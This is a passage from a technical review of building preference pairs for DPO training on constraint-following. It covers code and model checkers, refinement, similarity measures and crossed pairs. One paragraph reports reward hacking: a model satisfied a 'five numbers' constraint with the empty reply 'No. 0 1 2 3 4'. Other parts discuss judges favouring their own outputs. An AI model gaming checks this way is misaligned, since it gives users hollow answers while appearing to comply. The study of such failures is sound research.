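Code is usually the best way to check constraints that a program can express. Li and colleagues checked a model's responses to 108 IFEval prompts in three ways and compared the verdicts with those of IFEval's official code. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs selected with each kind of checker. The last column gives the share of IFEval prompts on which the trained model satisfied every constraint. Before training, the share was 71.2%.

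| Checker | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Correct fails | Wrong fails | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program for each constraint | 66 | 0 | 27 | 15 | 85.4% |
| One program for the whole prompt | 47 | 0 | 27 | 34 | 84.0% |
| A judging model | 52 | 4 | 23 | 29 | 80.8% |

A wrong pass can put a failing response on the chosen side of a pair, and a wrong fail can put a good response on the rejected side. The programs never wrongly passed a response, but they often wrongly failed one. Of the 42 responses that failed the separate programs, 15 had satisfied their prompts. Of the 52 that failed the judging model's check, 29 had satisfied theirs. Training on the judging model's pairs still improved the score by almost 10 points, so DPO seems to tolerate many wrong labels.

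Even official code has faults. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes an IFEval prompt that requires the character "#" at least four times, although the character-counting code accepts only the letters a to z. Another prompt requires the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas without using commas, so no response can satisfy it.

Programs written by a language model to check constraints can be too strict or test the wrong thing. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, gives an example of each. A program for Markdown formatting required a heading, a list and emphasised text, although any one of them should have been enough. A program meant to check for JSON also counted words, so a response that was only too long would appear to violate two constraints, and a developer might discard a clean pair. Human annotators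 corrected both programs.

But manual review doesn't remove every error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong labels in the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, even though its creators had used code and then verified each example by hand. In one example, the rejected response put the word "aside" in the required position and the chosen response didn't.

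Code also can't detect the damage to the meaning in the pair about yeast and gluten. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* gives an extreme example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, the model passed the check by replying "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Three judging models gave that reply an average of 2.00 out of 10 for how well it answered the request, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

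The paper's training method uses a measure that might help here, which is the average log-probability of a response's tokens when the prompt contains the request but not the constraint. "Yeast eats gluten" should score lower than "Yeast eats sugar", but "gluten strands" should score about as well as "protein strands". A developer could inspect any repair whose score falls sharply. A high score is only weak evidence of a good repair, because repeated phrases also raise it.

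### Judging models

Code can't check whether a letter sounds polite or an explanation suits beginners, so developers need models to judge whether a response meets such constraints. How reliable these models appear depends heavily on the test.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) matched 500 constraints with 500 tasks and, for each constraint, had strong models write one answer that satisfied it and one that violated it. Four open judging models classified between 91.5% and 94.9% of the answers correctly. They recognised at least 98% of the violations, but only 85% to 91% of the answers meant to satisfy the constraint.

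This is close to a best case, because Canaverde and colleagues had already removed constraints that judges often disagreed on, and a model told to violate a constraint will probably do so in an obvious way. The rejected response in a minimal-difference pair is more likely to be a *near miss*, a coherent response that satisfies most of its prompt's constraints but violates at least one.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on ordinary responses from a small model. Human annotators judged that the responses satisfied 555 of 653 constraints, partly satisfied 33 and violated 65. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 85.8% of these labels, but a judge that marked every constraint as satisfied would have matched 85.0%. Only three of the 11 judge setups beat that figure.

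Accuracy is therefore a poor measure on this data. Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.637, while the judge that always answers yes would get about 0.31. So the judges detect some failures but miss many, and most judges marked partly satisfied constraints as satisfied more often than as partly satisfied. This is a serious weakness when checking repairs, because a partial repair can end up as the chosen response.

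*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately collected hard cases. It started with real responses and kept the requirements on which four strong models gave different verdicts when judging a whole list at once. The four models then judged each of these requirements separately, and those they now agreed on went into the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models reviewed the four models' arguments, and a requirement went into the hard set only if both reached the same verdict. The table below gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied requirements and its accuracy on violated ones, so guessing scores 50%.

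| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

The scores on the hard set are approximate. o3 was one of the two models that set the labels, which inflates its own score, and people who checked a sample from both sets agreed with 85% of the labels. Still, a judge that does well on clear cases can evidently do little better than chance on disputed ones.

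As in earlier tests, judges did better when they considered one requirement at a time. On a sample from both sets, GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% when it judged each requirement separately and 70.4% when it judged the whole list in one pass, with written reasoning in both cases. The refiner in SPAR works through all the constraints in one pass. Pan and colleagues also found that judges had trouble with format structure, and suggested using code to check it.

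### A refiner that checks its own repairs

Cheng and colleagues tested SPAR's refiner on LLMBar, a benchmark in which some responses follow an instruction and others subtly depart from it. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged 53.8% of them correctly, where guessing would score about 50%. After three rounds of training, the refiner reached 68.3%, slightly above the 67.4% of GPT-4o-Mini, which had supplied its initial training data. It still misjudged nearly a third of the responses.

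The trained refiner passed 90.5% of its own repairs on the 200 test examples, while GPT-4o passed 79.0% of the same repairs. Of the repairs made by GPT-4o-Mini, GPT-4o again passed 79.0%, but the refiner passed only 71.0%. Cheng and colleagues call this a potential self-evaluation bias.

Selection could explain much of the gap. Tree search stops when the refiner accepts a version, so the refiner is bound to approve of the final repairs, including any it has misjudged. When the refiner wrote a single repair without search, it passed 65.0% of the results, while GPT-4o passed 69.5%. If the gap came only from the refiner favouring its own writing, it should have passed more of these repairs than GPT-4o too.

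Whatever the cause, some labels are wrong. Of the 200 searched repairs, the refiner accepted 181 and GPT-4o accepted 158, so GPT-4o must have rejected at least 23 of those 181, or about one in eight. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but where its rejections are correct, both responses in the pair violate the prompt and DPO trains on whatever else differs between them.

The problem should be worst for difficult constraints. Let $r$ be the probability that a repair truly works, $s$ the probability that the checker passes a working repair, and $f$ the probability that it passes a faulty one. The share of accepted repairs that really work is then

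$$
\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}
$$

If a checker is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect repairs, $s$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.1. When half of all repairs work, 90% of the accepted ones are correct, but when only one in ten works, 50% are. Search keeps trying on harder prompts, where few repairs work, until something passes, so it adds more of the least reliable pairs to the data. Voting five times, as SPAR does, corrects random errors but not mistakes the refiner makes consistently.

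Other studies disagree about how much models favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared judges' verdicts with code checks on IFEval's objective requirements. When a response failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) compared four models' judgments of corrections to their own drafts with a different model's judgments of the same corrections, and found little or no self-preference.

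These findings are compatible because overlooking one's own failure is different from rejecting a good correction to it. SPAR can still make the error Pombal and colleagues measured. The obvious safeguard is to let the refiner guide the search but have code or an unrelated model check the final pair.

### Measuring how close two responses are

Two simple measures are common. Levenshtein edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one response into the other. Jaccard similarity measures overlap between the sets of distinct tokens in the two responses, $A$ and $B$:

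$$
J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}
$$

The table shows both measures for the bread example. The Jaccard calculation uses whole words as tokens and ignores case. The last column is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the number of characters in the longer response.

| Pair | Jaccard | Edit distance | Similarity adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.89 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Broken constraint | 0.89 | 35 | 0.78 |
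| Damaged sense | 0.89 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Wrong label | 0.94 | 10 | 0.92 |

Similarity measures can show that a repair was small, but not that it was right. Jaccard similarity doesn't distinguish the clean pair from either bad repair, and it ranks the pair with the wrong label as the closest. Edit distance detects the extra bullet but barely separates the clean pair from the one whose repair damages the meaning.

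Jaccard similarity and edit distance can also give conflicting results on real data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used both to compare CLAIR with their other datasets. Pairs of responses from other models had less than half the Jaccard similarity of two samples from the same model, yet their edit distance was slightly lower. Edit distance grows with length, so shorter responses can look closer even when they share few words. Jaccard similarity ignores word order and repetition.

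D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that CLAIR has the best contrasts "by a wide margin". That is fair when CLAIR is compared with fresh answers from a stronger model. Compared with two samples from the same model, CLAIR's pairs have only 4 points more overlap and 12% fewer edits.

Cheng and colleagues reported similarly modest figures for SPAR, with a string-level similarity of 0.90 for refined pairs and 0.85 for independently sampled ones. The gap would probably be larger if refinement usually changed only one sentence. They don't say how they calculated similarity, and 0.85 is surprisingly high for texts that a model wrote separately, so the measure may depend heavily on words and letters that most English texts share. The average could also combine tiny corrections with complete rewrites, and a distribution of edit sizes would show whether it does.

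### Constraints that permit no small edit

Some constraints make it impossible to keep the two responses close. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* used only IFEval constraint types whose violations a single minimal edit could fix. These include keywords, closing phrases, postscripts, comma bans and lists of up to four bullets, but not word limits or response language.

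The selection also includes writing everything in capitals, which shows that a simple edit can still be large. One command converts the whole text without changing its meaning, but the edit distance is very large because every lower-case letter changes.

A length constraint allows a small edit only if the response narrowly misses the limit. For the bread prompt, a 62-word answer needs to lose three words, which might all be adjectives. An 80-word answer has to lose 21, probably along with some of its content. With a minimum length, the edit has to add content as well as words, and the model may learn from that content as well as from the length.

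Changing the language, as with the French story and its translation, replaces nearly every word but can keep the content. Tone is even harder to change on its own. To make a blunt letter polite, a writer may have to change the greeting, the verbs, the order of the points and how directly the writer makes the request. Some of those changes also alter the letter's content, and there is no clear line between the two.

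Editing a text to satisfy a ban on a common letter can be easy or nearly impossible, depending on how long the text is. One prompt in *MCJudgeBench* asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree." Changing this to "A fox hops by a tall oak" takes only three new words. In a long story, almost every sentence would need rewriting.

Lee and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to reword responses without changing which constraints they satisfied. They discarded 81 of 282 attempts, mostly because the output was so tightly constrained that it was hard to change meaningfully. One response was a floor plan drawn with underscores and vertical bars, whose outer walls didn't enclose all the rooms and labels. Fixing it would probably mean redrawing much of the plan.

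A developer who discards every pair above a fixed edit distance will lose most examples of tone, language and large changes in length. The remaining data will mainly teach keywords and closing phrases. A fairer test would compare each repair with the smallest one that could have worked. If an 80-word answer has to lose 21 words, a repair that cuts 23 is close to minimal even though it removes more than a quarter of the text. For tone and language, that minimum is hard to calculate, so it is more useful to check whether the content stayed the same.

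## Refined, branched and independently sampled pairs compared

Two responses can be close because they share most of their text, or because they satisfy nearly the same number of constraints. Suppose a prompt asks for a story about a girl in a forest that includes the word "lantern", has exactly one exclamation mark and ends with "The devil is in the details." The table shows four possible rejected responses to pair with a story that satisfies all three constraints.

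| | Violates one constraint | Violates all three |
|---|---|---|
| Light edit of the chosen story | The same story with the wrong ending | The same story with the wrong ending, a basket instead of a lantern, and no exclamation mark |
| Story written separately | A different plot with the wrong ending | A different plot with the wrong ending, no lantern and no exclamation mark |

The rows differ in how much text the pair shares, and the columns differ in constraint contrast. The distinction matters because two pieces of advice that seem to conflict are about different kinds of difference. In SPAR, Cheng and colleagues recommend pairs whose text differs as little as possible. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* that pairs with a larger difference in constraints satisfied train better models.

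### Letter sequences and stories

Cheng and colleagues built two artificial tasks in which they could add or omit an interfering factor. In the first, the model has to write a given letter a given number of times, such as 12 letters "a", in upper or lower case. The rejected response is always in lower case and has the wrong number of letters. The wrong count of ten in this table is a made-up example.

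| | Rejected | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Refined pair | aaaaaaaaaa | aaaaaaaaaaaa |
| Interfering pair | aaaaaaaaaa | AAAAAAAAAAAA |

Both chosen responses are correct, but the refined pairs were better for training the model to write the right number of letters. The model quickly learned to write in upper case from the interfering pairs, although no prompt had asked for it.

The DPO loss explains why upper case is so easy to learn. Suppose the model starts its answer with "a" 98% of the time and "A" 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 10% and 90%. This adds about 6.1 nats to the reward margin of every interfering pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on each pair falls from 0.693 to 0.434, and later updates from it shrink to about 70% of their original size, even though the model counts no better. In the refined pair, the first ten letters cancel out of the margin if each is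 a separate token, so the model can lower the loss only by changing when it stops.

This task is a worst case because uppercase text accompanies success in every pair. It shows that DPO can learn an interfering factor instead of the constraint, but not how often that happens with ordinary data.

The second task is more realistic. The model has to write a story with specified first and last sentences. The rejected response lacks one of these sentences. The chosen response has both, and it tells the same story as the rejected response in a refined pair but a different story in an interfering pair. Refined pairs made the model more accurate, while interfering pairs made it less accurate than before training.

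That result is surprising, since differences in plot should average out over many pairs. One possible reason is that a rejected story without the required opening may still have the required ending, so DPO lowers the probability of a correct sentence. In a refined pair, the chosen response has the same ending after nearly the same text, so DPO also raises that sentence's probability, and the two effects almost cancel. They may not cancel when the ending follows two different stories. Another possibility is that the alternative stories had a style of their own, which would make style a consistent difference, like upper case. Cheng and colleagues don't say where those stories came from.

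In both tasks, the chosen response in every kind of pair satisfies one more constraint than the rejected one. The experiments therefore vary how similar the two responses are in wording, but not how many constraints separate them.

### SPAR without refined pairs

Cheng and colleagues also removed refinement from the full SPAR pipeline. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this lowered the final strict IFEval score by 2.6 points for whole prompts and 1.6 points for individual constraints, and lowered the FollowBench score by 3.1 points. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the model before self-play and of two methods that use independently sampled pairs.

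| | IFEval prompts | IFEval constraints | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 73.4 | 80.6 | 66.8 |
| SPAR without refinement | 75.4 | 82.1 | 65.7 |
| Self-Rewarding | 74.1 | 81.7 | 67.0 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 75.4 | 82.3 | 67.3 |
| SPAR | 78.0 | 83.7 | 68.8 |

Without refinement, self-play still improved the IFEval scores, but only by about half as much. The difference of 2.6 points amounts to about 14 of the 541 prompts. On FollowBench, self-play without refinement lowered the model's score by 1.1 points.

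The paper doesn't specify what replaced the refined pairs. The obvious substitute is a passing and a failing response from the actor to the same prompt, but this would change more than how similar the two texts are. Prompts on which every response fails would produce no pairs, so the hardest prompts would drop out and the number of pairs might fall. The refiner would also lose the roughly 4,000 corrections it trains on each round, so it might judge responses less accurately and mislabel more of the actor's pairs.

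Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding give a rough idea of how much these other changes matter. Their IFEval scores are close to those of SPAR without refinement, which suggests that independently sampled pairs usually lead to about that score. But on FollowBench they beat it by 1.3 and 1.6 points, so some of the 3.1 points SPAR loses there without refinement probably come from something other than the interfering factors in the pairs.

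### Pairs that branch from a shared opening

Kim and colleagues studied pairs that share an opening and then diverge. They wrote 23 constraints that code can check and that differ from IFEval's, such as alliteration of a certain length, an exact number of parentheses, sentences that each have more words than the one before, or a final line that begins with "TL;DR".

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then turned them into prompts by removing the constraints from existing prompts, writing new tasks in the same style, and adding a random combination of compatible constraints to each new task. One prompt asks for a study guide to the American Revolution with a specified first sentence, an eighth sentence in capitals, exactly seven parentheses and a "TL;DR" at the end. The final set had about 48,000 prompts, split almost equally between those with four, five and six constraints.

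For independently sampled pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and code counted the constraints each one satisfied. Kim and colleagues then selected pairs with particular counts, such as a chosen response that satisfies four constraints and a rejected one that satisfies one. They call this rejection sampling. In a separate test, the benefit of sampling more responses levelled off at around 32, so 64 should have been enough.

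For pairs with a shared opening, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) had applied to steps of reasoning. Each node in the tree is a partial response, and each branch adds a limited number of tokens. The search repeats three steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from a partial response $s$, the search follows the continuation $a$ with the highest value of

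$$
Q(s,a) + c\,\Pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}
$$

Here $Q$ is the average reward found so far after that continuation, $\Pi$ is the model's average probability for its tokens, and $N$ is the number of visits. The constant $c$, which was 1, sets how strongly the search favours continuations it has rarely tried.

2. **Expansion.** The model writes four new continuations and completes each of them four times. The reward for a continuation is 80% the average share of constraints its completions satisfy, according to code, and 20% the model's own judgment of whether the text so far fits the requested topic and tone.

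3. **Backpropagation.** The search adds the new rewards to the averages of all the earlier nodes on that path.

Kim and colleagues made each preference pair from two continuations of the same partial response and a completed version of each. Only the code's count determined which was chosen. For the lantern prompt, both stories might begin "Mara lit her lantern and stepped into the forest," but one could then lead to the required ending and the other to "They lived happily ever after."

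In a branched pair, the shared opening cancels out of the reward margin, but everything after the branch can differ, including plot and length. Branched pairs are therefore much less alike than two copies of a story that differ only in their endings. Continuations that branch at the start share nothing, and the paper doesn't report how long the shared openings usually were.

A shared opening also tends to reduce constraint contrast. If the prompt requires a particular first sentence, two responses with the same opening either both have it or both lack it. This may help explain why, for prompts with five constraints, tree search produced more low-contrast pairs and fewer high-contrast pairs than rejection sampling.

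### What a shared opening adds

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each set of pairs and tested it on IFEval and on three harder sets of about 500 prompts. The harder sets combine four, five or six of IFEval's constraint types. The model answered every prompt 16 times, and the score is the share of responses that satisfied all the constraints. Before training, it scored 71.71 on IFEval.

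The next table gives the IFEval scores after training on prompts with four constraints. Within each row, both methods used the same numbers of pairs and prompts.

| Constraints satisfied (chosen against rejected) | Independently sampled | Shared opening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 3 | 76.74 | 79.59 | +2.85 |
| 3 against 2 | 77.52 | 77.89 | +0.37 |
| 4 against 2 | 78.86 | 79.68 | +0.82 |
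| 3 against 1 | 80.06 | 79.94 | −0.12 |
| 4 against 1 | 79.24 | 79.48 | +0.24 |
| 3 against 0 | 80.06 | 79.39 | −0.67 |

The rows can't be compared with each other because they use different numbers of pairs. In another experiment with a different amount of data, the 4-against-3 pairs with shared openings scored 75.65 instead of 79.59.

The shared opening helped most when the two responses differed by a single constraint. When they differed by three, it had almost no effect or slightly lowered the score. The same trend appears when the results for prompts with four and five constraints are averaged. Each number below is the mean of four comparisons.

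| Constraint contrast | Gain from a shared opening on IFEval | Gain on the four-constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +3.2 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

Interfering factors would produce this pattern. When two separately written stories differ by only one constraint, most of their differences are unrelated to the label, so removing some of that unrelated text should help. When they differ by three constraints, more of the difference is useful and the rest does less harm.

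For prompts with six constraints, shared openings did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, but the gain didn't shrink as the contrast grew. None of these comparisons used a contrast of one, where the gain was largest elsewhere.

Across all 24 comparisons, including some that mixed several levels of contrast, pairs with shared openings led to higher IFEval scores 19 times, by an average of 0.5 points. Kim and colleagues describe the gain as marginal but consistent, and say it usually doesn't justify the extra complexity of tree search. That seems right, especially since each comparison uses only one score per method. Tree search also steers the model towards promising continuations, so the shared text may not account for all of the gain.

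### The effect of constraint contrast

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the amount of data the same and varied the contrast. These are the IFEval scores for pairs whose chosen response satisfies all four constraints.

| Constraints the rejected response satisfies | Independently sampled | Shared opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.24 | 79.48 |
| 2 | 77.44 | 77.76 |
| 3 | 74.09 | 75.65 |

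Low contrast was clearly worse with both kinds of pair, though less so when the pairs shared an opening. Reducing the difference from three constraints to one lowered performance by 5.2 points with independently sampled pairs and 3.8 points with shared openings.

The top row is identical to the 4-against-1 row in the earlier table, so the two experiments probably share those runs. If so, both methods had the same amount of data here too, so the two columns are comparable. Averaged over prompts with four and five constraints, the gain from a shared opening was 1.3 points at a contrast of one, 0.5 at two and zero at three, which is close to the earlier pattern.

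Huang and colleagues, who reverse unsatisfied constraints in the prompt, also found that pairs differing on only one constraint gave the worst results. They trained on 5,000 pairs at each level of difference and tested the models on SysBench, where constraints in a system prompt apply to a whole conversation. The models satisfied every constraint in 67.7% of instructions when the training pairs differed on one constraint, 70.3% when they differed on two, and 69.9% when they differed on three or more. On Multi-IF, scores rose with each increase in the number of differing constraints.

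They blame errors by the judging model, since one wrong verdict can reverse the label of a pair that differs on a single constraint. Such errors probably contributed to their own result. But Kim and colleagues used code to count constraints and found a larger drop, so judging errors can't be the whole explanation.

Conflicts within the pair, where the rejected response satisfies a constraint that the chosen one violates, can't explain it either. Such conflicts are impossible in 4-against-3 pairs, yet with independent sampling these pairs scored 74.09 and 3-against-2 pairs scored 74.60.

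A simpler explanation is that low-contrast pairs contain fewer violations to learn from. A thousand 4-against-1 pairs contain 3,000 violations, while a thousand 4-against-3 pairs contain 1,000. The violations may also be less varied, because a response that misses only one constraint will usually miss a hard one.

If this is right, adding low-contrast pairs should make up for some of the difference. The two scores for 4-against-3 pairs with shared openings, 75.65 and 79.59, fit this if the higher score came from a larger dataset. It probably did, because tree search produces many such pairs, but Kim and colleagues don't give the dataset sizes. The corresponding scores for independently sampled pairs rose less, from 74.09 to 76.74.

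A mixture of contrasts sometimes worked better than high contrast alone. With shared openings and four constraints per prompt, the IFEval score was 78.49 when every rejected response satisfied only one constraint and 79.97 when the rejected responses satisfied one, two or three. With five constraints per prompt, the mixture lowered the score slightly, from 78.88 to 78.47. The main text's "sometimes" describes these results better than the abstract's claim that a mixture often performs best.

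### Does the chosen response need to be perfect?

The chosen response didn't have to satisfy every constraint. At the same data size, models trained on independently sampled pairs scored 79.04 on IFEval when the chosen response satisfied three constraints and the rejected response satisfied none, and 79.24 when they satisfied four and one. When the paired responses shared an opening, the scores were 78.30 and 79.48. Kim and colleagues conclude that the difference between the responses matters more than how many constraints either one satisfies.

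*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about response quality in general. It finds that the quality of the chosen response affects the result most, and that greater contrast between the chosen and rejected responses helps largely because the chosen response is then better. Both findings could be true, since missing one constraint out of four may lower quality only slightly, and the same model wrote all the responses that Kim and colleagues compared. Neither finding implies that a poor response would work as the chosen one.

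The rejected responses also matter. When Kim and colleagues trained the model to imitate only the chosen responses from a mixed set with shared openings, it scored 73.30 on IFEval, compared with 79.97 after DPO on the full pairs. None of the training constraints came from IFEval, so the model must have learned something that carries over to other kinds of constraint.

There is also an argument for smaller differences. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that DPO's updates shrink once the model strongly favours the chosen response, so the model may soon have little left to learn from pairs that are easy to tell apart. But this applies only after the model has learned the difference. Kim and colleagues trained for only one pass through their data, and the high-contrast pairs still did better.

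*AIR* (2025) found an advantage for small differences in general quality. The researchers collected five responses to each prompt from various models and measured how much their quality scores varied. Training on prompts with low variation beat training on prompts with higher variation by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, which both test general quality. But the researchers selected prompts rather than pairs, so the gains may have come from better prompts. Two responses can also have similar quality scores even if one misses a constraint, so this result is weak evidence about constraint contrast.

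### Similar text without a useful difference

The experiments with BMC already suggested that similarity isn't enough to make a good pair. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, also tested this on general chat data. They proposed a score for pairs that is high when the responses differ a lot in quality but little in other ways:

$$
\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}
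$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits between the responses, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model.

Datasets with higher DCRM tended to produce larger gains on AlpacaEval, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was −0.51 for edit distance alone and 0.43 for reward difference alone, so gains tended to be larger when paired responses were more similar in text or differed more in quality. However, the datasets also differed in which models wrote the responses.

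In a more direct test, Huang and Goyal used several Llama-2-7B-Chat responses to each prompt and changed only how they selected a pair from them. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Selection rule | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 12.57 |
| Smallest distance, ignoring the reward difference | 14.81 |
| Largest reward difference | 22.36 |
| Highest DCRM | 22.41 |

Selecting for similarity alone lost most of the benefit of training, because it removed the useful differences along with the rest. Adding similarity to the reward difference hardly helped this model, but it raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's win rate from 22.80 to 24.77.

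These results don't count against minimal-difference pairs, which always differ on a constraint. They also show little about nearly identical text, because even after selection by DCRM, the two responses for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were 356 token edits apart on average, down from 434.

Huang and Goyal also found a naturally occurring counterpart to the upper-case letters in the style differences between two models. They paired responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT with responses from a weaker model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and always labelled Gemma's as chosen. The trained models picked up stylistic features of Gemma's responses, such as their more frequent emojis. The win rate of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fell from 14.15 to 10.31.

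When a reward model labelled the same pairs, the win rate rose to 20.01. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher in about 70% of pairs, so Gemma's style no longer predicted the label perfectly. The reward model's labels were also probably more accurate, so the weaker link between style and label may explain only part of the improvement.

Greater contrast can introduce an interfering factor. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) trained models to write summaries supported by evidence, using an automatic verifier to find unsupported claims. When the researchers stopped matching the two summaries in each pair for usefulness, the difference in verifier scores grew, but the chosen summaries made fewer claims than the rejected ones. The trained model repeated itself more and made fewer supported claims. A summary can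 avoid unsupported claims by saying less, just as a story can meet a word limit by leaving out most of the plot.

### Corrected and sampled pairs on later models

Li and colleagues reran SPAR and also used DPO to compare two other sources of pairs on the same Qwen and Llama models, again with 12,000 training examples. The corrected pairs came from *From Complex to Simple*, an earlier method in which a stronger model corrects a weaker model's response. In the sampled pairs, DeepSeek v3.1 wrote the chosen responses and the model in training wrote the rejected ones. Each score is the share of prompts for which the response satisfied every constraint.

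| Benchmark | Qwen: original | Sampled pairs | Corrected pairs | Llama: original | Sampled pairs | Corrected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 76.9 |
| IFBench | 26.5 | 24.8 | 27.6 | 22.5 | 23.8 | 33.7 |
| Perturbed-IF | 42.5 | 51.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 53.0 |
| FollowBench | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 | 51.5 | 46.8 | 50.8 |

Neither kind of pair was better overall. Corrected pairs did better on IFBench and FollowBench for both models, and sampled pairs did better on IFEval and Perturbed-IF. Sampled pairs left both models about 5 points below their original FollowBench scores.

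The comparison changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of similar text. The corrected pairs came from an existing dataset with its own prompts, while the sampled pairs may have come from prompts more like those in IFEval, which would explain their advantage on that benchmark. The sampled pairs also have the same weakness as the pairs with Gemma's emojis, because one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one.

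### The combination neither study tested

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested whether higher constraint contrast helps when the two responses share nearly all their text. The top right cell of the table at the start of the section shows this case, where a few small edits to one story break all three constraints.

In both of Cheng and colleagues' artificial tasks, the two responses differed on a single constraint. Some refined pairs in the full SPAR pipeline probably differed on several, since its prompts contain two to four constraints. But the refiner gives each response a single verdict, and the paper doesn't report results by the number of violations each correction fixed. Kim and colleagues deliberately varied the contrast, but their most similar pairs shared only an opening.

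If the two findings combine, lightly edited pairs with high contrast should do best, since their responses differ by several violations and little else. These pairs are also easy to make when small edits can break the constraints. A model could replace "lantern" with "basket", delete the exclamation mark and change the ending, and code could confirm all three violations.

One reason for doubt is that the rejected responses might no longer resemble the model's own mistakes. On the four-constraint test set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied 71.5% of the constraints before training, so it missed about one per response on average. A story that breaks three at once would be less typical, and lowering its probability might do little to prevent the more common single failures.

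A direct test would train one model on each of the four kinds of pair in that first table, using the same prompts and the same number of pairs. A second set of runs could match the total number of violations instead. If low contrast still did worse in those runs, having fewer violations could not be the reason.

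## Whether the model learns the constraint or learns to avoid the response

The DPO loss on the story pair falls whether the model learns to use the ending the prompt requires or only learns to avoid "They lived happily ever after" under every prompt.

To separate the two, let $s(x,y)$ be how far training has raised the log-probability of response $y$ after prompt $x$, which is the quantity written $\Delta$ earlier. Part of it depends on the response alone, and part depends on the prompt too:

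$$
s(x,y) = a(y) + b(x,y)
$$

Suppose prompt $x_1$ requires the sentence about the devil, $y_1$ is the story that ends with it, and $y_2$ is the same story with the happy ending. The reward margin is

$$
M_1 = \big[a(y_1) - a(y_2)\big] + \big[b(x_1,y_1) - b(x_1,y_2)\big]
$$

The first bracket can make this margin as large as the loss rewards, even if the second stays at zero. This holds even when the responses are nearly identical. The shared story cancels, so plot and style no longer contribute to the difference in $a(y)$, but $a(y)$ can still be higher for one ending than the other.

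### Adding the reversed pair

*Crossed pairs* use the same two responses under two prompts, with the preference reversed under the second. If prompt $x_2$ requires the ending "They lived happily ever after", $y_2$ becomes the chosen response, and its margin is

$$
M_2 = \big[a(y_2) - a(y_1)\big] + \big[b(x_2,y_2) - b(x_2,y_1)\big]
$$

In the sum of the two margins, $a(y)$ cancels:

$$
M_1 + M_2 = b(x_1,y_1) - b(x_1,y_2) + b(x_2,y_2) - b(x_2,y_1)
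$$

The table compares a model that has only learned to avoid the happy ending with one that follows the prompt, using $\beta = 0.1$.

| What the model learned | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | Loss on the first pair | Average loss on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid the happy ending | 5 | −5 | 0.474 | 0.724 |
| To use the required ending | 5 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

Only the second pair can distinguish the models. If a model's score depends only on the response, its two margins are equal and opposite, so its average loss on crossed pairs can't fall below the starting value of 0.693.

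The same margins can also measure each part. Any amount that depends only on $y$ could count toward either $a$ or $b$, so the split needs a convention. A natural one is to define $a(y)$ as the average of $s$ over the two prompts. The response-only preference for $y_1$ is then $(M_1 - M_2)/2$, and the prompt-dependent preference is $(M_1 + M_2)/2$.

A low loss on crossed pairs doesn't prove that a model follows constraints in general, because it may have memorised which response goes with which prompt. Testing the model on crossed pairs it hasn't trained on is more useful.

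### Varied constraints without reversed pairs

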